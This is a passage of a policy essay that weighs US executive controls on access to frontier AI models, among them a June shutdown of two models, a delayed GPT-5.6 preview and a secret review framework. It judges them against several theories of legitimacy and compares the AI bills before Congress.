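The framework is harder to judge because the order limits only part of the delay. The 30 days cover the period before release to trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long those partners may then have exclusive access. Two weeks of exclusive access would be a minor inconvenience to everyone else, but a year might put the partners' competitors out of business.

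### The republican test

Republican theorists of freedom would object to all three controls, including the mild one. Nobody outside the government and the companies knows how an organisation becomes a trusted partner, so a rejected applicant can't tell whether the reason was weak security or a hostile official. The applicant can't appeal either. The clause denying enforceable rights is routine in executive orders, but here it leaves people without a remedy under the only document that describes the process.

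The Center for American Progress imagines the White House giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened. A republican theorist of freedom would object to the possibility alone, since the Democrats would have to rely on the president's restraint and might never find out that they had been refused.

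Companies have a similar problem. When the Commerce Department sent its letter, Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models. Officials may have had good technical reasons for the letter, but other developers could not tell whether the government was reacting to a dangerous model or to a company it disliked, so the safe response was to avoid annoying the government.

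Three days after the executive order, the president signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The executive therefore gets early and wide use of models that courts, journalists and opposition parties may have to wait for. The order does favour some weaker parties by directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. A rural hospital would be better off with a published right to apply than depending on an official's discretion.

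### The duty to protect

The government's case is strongest here. If a model can find thousands of flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power stations, a state that let everyone have it without giving defenders a head start would be neglecting its citizens.

The duty also explains why an official might act first and give reasons later. The June controls lasted 18 days, after which the executive restored the liberty it had taken away. This is some evidence for Posner and Vermeule's view that governments relax emergency measures, though a lawsuit and considerable public criticism may have contributed.

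A head start helps only if somebody uses it, so Gold Eagle matters at least as much as the restrictions. Its legal and financial support looked weak. The programme depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about threats, and as of July that law was due to lapse at the end of September. A senior official admitted that without it the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". The order put the Treasury in charge of forming the clearinghouse, but the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for it in the next year's budget. Someone who took the duty to protect seriously would worry more about these weaknesses than about which customers get GPT-5.6 first.

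### Public justification

Secret evidence can sometimes be necessary, but the government is also keeping its rules secret, even though the executive order required only the benchmark to be classified. A critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, an online discussion of the order, noted that most researchers at AI companies have no security clearance, so they might not know whether the order covers the model they are training.

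Officials could not justify keeping the framework secret by saying that publication would help developers game the tests, because the largest developers have already read it. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers mostly have not. Officials could also say that publication would help hostile states avoid the tests. That is a good reason to hide the test questions, but not to hide who conducts the review, how long it can last or how an organisation becomes a trusted partner.

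Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a sensible compromise. The government would keep the detailed tests classified but publish a simpler threshold, based on computing power or general capability, so developers would know whether to expect a review. Citizens could then debate the threshold without learning hacking methods from the tests.

Secrecy also hinders other lawmakers. At the end of its session in August, California's legislature was considering its own AI standards without having seen the federal ones, so its members could not know whether they were filling a gap or repeating what Washington already did.

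### Proportionality

Preventing attacks on critical infrastructure is an important aim, so all three controls pass the first step. The June directive fails on necessity. A deadline of several days might have let Anthropic find a way to separate users instead of cutting everyone off. The government also showed that a milder measure was available when it let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again later that month.

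How much the directive achieved depends on how likely each user was to cause a catastrophe, which nobody knows. Suppose the two models had 10 million users, and each had a one in 100 million chance a year of causing one. Closing the models for 18 days would then have removed about a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe, which would easily justify the closure. If each user's yearly chance was one in a trillion, the closure would have removed a chance of about one in two million, which would not justify it.

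The framework has a problem with suitability because it exempts open models. Critics usually object that attackers can turn to an open-weight substitute. The exemption also means that the government reviews closed models before release but not open ones, although advance review matters more for open models because nobody can withdraw published weights. If officials discover after release that a closed model is dangerous, the developer can withdraw it, as Anthropic did within hours.

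The exemption has some justification. American open-weight models lag behind closed ones, so closed models with similar capabilities will usually have gone through a review first, and the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models would be unlikely to volunteer for one. But if an American company planned to publish the weights of a model that could guide a novice in making a pandemic virus, the framework as reported would provide no safeguard.

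### Safeguards against abuse

Several offices share the work. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security designed the framework, the NSA's director decides which models it covers, and officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. Sharing the work may prevent careless mistakes, but all these officials ultimately answer to the same president, so they are poor protection against a president who wants to reward a friend. Gao reported that in August the White House had still not put any one department or official in full charge, which makes it harder to know whom to blame.

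The order has no expiry date. Outside auditors will soon check the companies, but nobody outside the executive routinely checks the officials who decide on access. In October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But no official has to tell the public how many models the government delayed or how many partners it refused.

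Courts have been the most useful check so far. Legion's suit forced the government to defend its use of export law, and Protect Democracy's suit at least established that the records exist. Both suits depended on outsiders knowing that something had happened. If the government had quietly asked Anthropic to delay a model nobody had heard of, no customer would have known to sue.

### Where the tests agree and where they part

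| Test | June directive | GPT-5.6 preview | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Too weak for a shutdown | Enough for a short delay | Enough for a short delay |
| Liberal | Fails | Passes | Depends on how long partners keep their lead |
| Republican | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Duty to protect | Passes as a brief emergency measure | Passes | Passes if defenders use the time |
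| Public justification | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Proportionality | Fails on necessity | Passes | Doubtful on suitability |
| Safeguards | Weak, though a customer could sue | Almost none | Weak |

The interference and domination tests differ most clearly on the GPT-5.6 preview. The delay was a small interference, since it lasted twelve days and the company agreed to it. But the arrangement raises a concern about domination, because officials approved customers one at a time, under no rule, and the company had reason to fear refusing. This difference matters more as the practice is repeated, because a single short delay does little harm, but a habit of asking permission could last for decades.

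Even with better evidence, the tests would give different results. Suppose the government proved that Mythos 5 could have guided an amateur to an attack that killed a million people. The shutdown would then satisfy a liberal, and it would probably be proportionate. A republican would agree that somebody had to stop the model, but would still object to a private letter from an official bound by no published standard. Publishing the rules would answer much of the republican's complaint, but it would not show that the danger was real.

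None of the tests justifies keeping the whole framework secret. Even the duty to protect justifies hiding only the details that would help an attacker. Publishing the rest is therefore the obvious first reform, and the president could order it without waiting for Congress.

On the present evidence, giving defenders a short head start is legitimate in principle, but the government has done so illegitimately. The June directive was unjustified in its actual form, even if officials were right to worry about the models. The Center for American Progress comes close to this view, accepting that action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

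### The bills before Congress

Congress could replace this arrangement with a statute, but it is unlikely to. At the end of September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. The companies also want different laws. According to Gao, OpenAI wants one national standard to replace the states' rules, Google favours an industry-backed auditor under federal supervision, and Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early limits on open models.

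The Frontier Act has supporters from both parties in the House. The Center for American Progress, which wants a framework with clear processes and requirements for frontier models, regards the act as an early attempt at one. Passing such a statute would answer the complaint that the executive acted without authority, because legislators whom voters can remove would have set the terms. The statute would satisfy most of the republican test if it included published criteria and an appeal, and it would satisfy the liberal test if it limited the partners' head start. A statute that only required the NSA to continue as before would be lawful but fail both tests.

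The centre treats the AI Kill Switch Act as another early attempt. Giving the executive explicit power to shut down a dangerous model would serve the duty to protect, and would end the argument about whether a chatbot's answer is an export. But without limits, it would make the June directive easier to repeat. The centre would allow only a temporary power, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to override it. A law with those limits would make the worst of the three controls acceptable, because an official could still act within hours but would have to defend the decision within days.

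Two narrower proposals would help with evidence and openness. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. Neither would settle who may use a model, but legislators would know more when they had to decide.

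Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would do most to restrain the government. Officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Had this been law in June, the Commerce Department would have needed a judge's agreement to block the two models. That would have protected Anthropic's customers and made it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against favouritism.

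The draft does badly on the duty to protect because of the word "imminent". Under the higher of the two earlier assumptions, a model with 10 million users carries a 63% risk of catastrophe over ten years, but only about a 0.8% risk in any one month. A judge could reasonably decide that a danger this unlikely to happen within the month is not imminent, and could decide the same every month until the attack. The government would also rarely be able to name an attacker, since the people it fears most may have clean records.

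Anthropic wrote the draft and would also be subject to it, which is a reason to read it carefully. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would override some state laws, although Anthropic had said it opposed doing that unless the federal law was at least as strong. The company has promised to reword the part on state laws.

Congress could keep the judge but change the standard the government must meet. To suspend a release for 30 days, the government might have to show good evidence of what the model can do, such as a trial in which novices completed the hardest steps of an attack with its help. To block the release for longer, officials would have to return to court and show that the developer's safeguards had failed and that no milder control would work. A court can assess that kind of evidence, and the government would not have to prove when the first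 catastrophe will come, which nobody can do.
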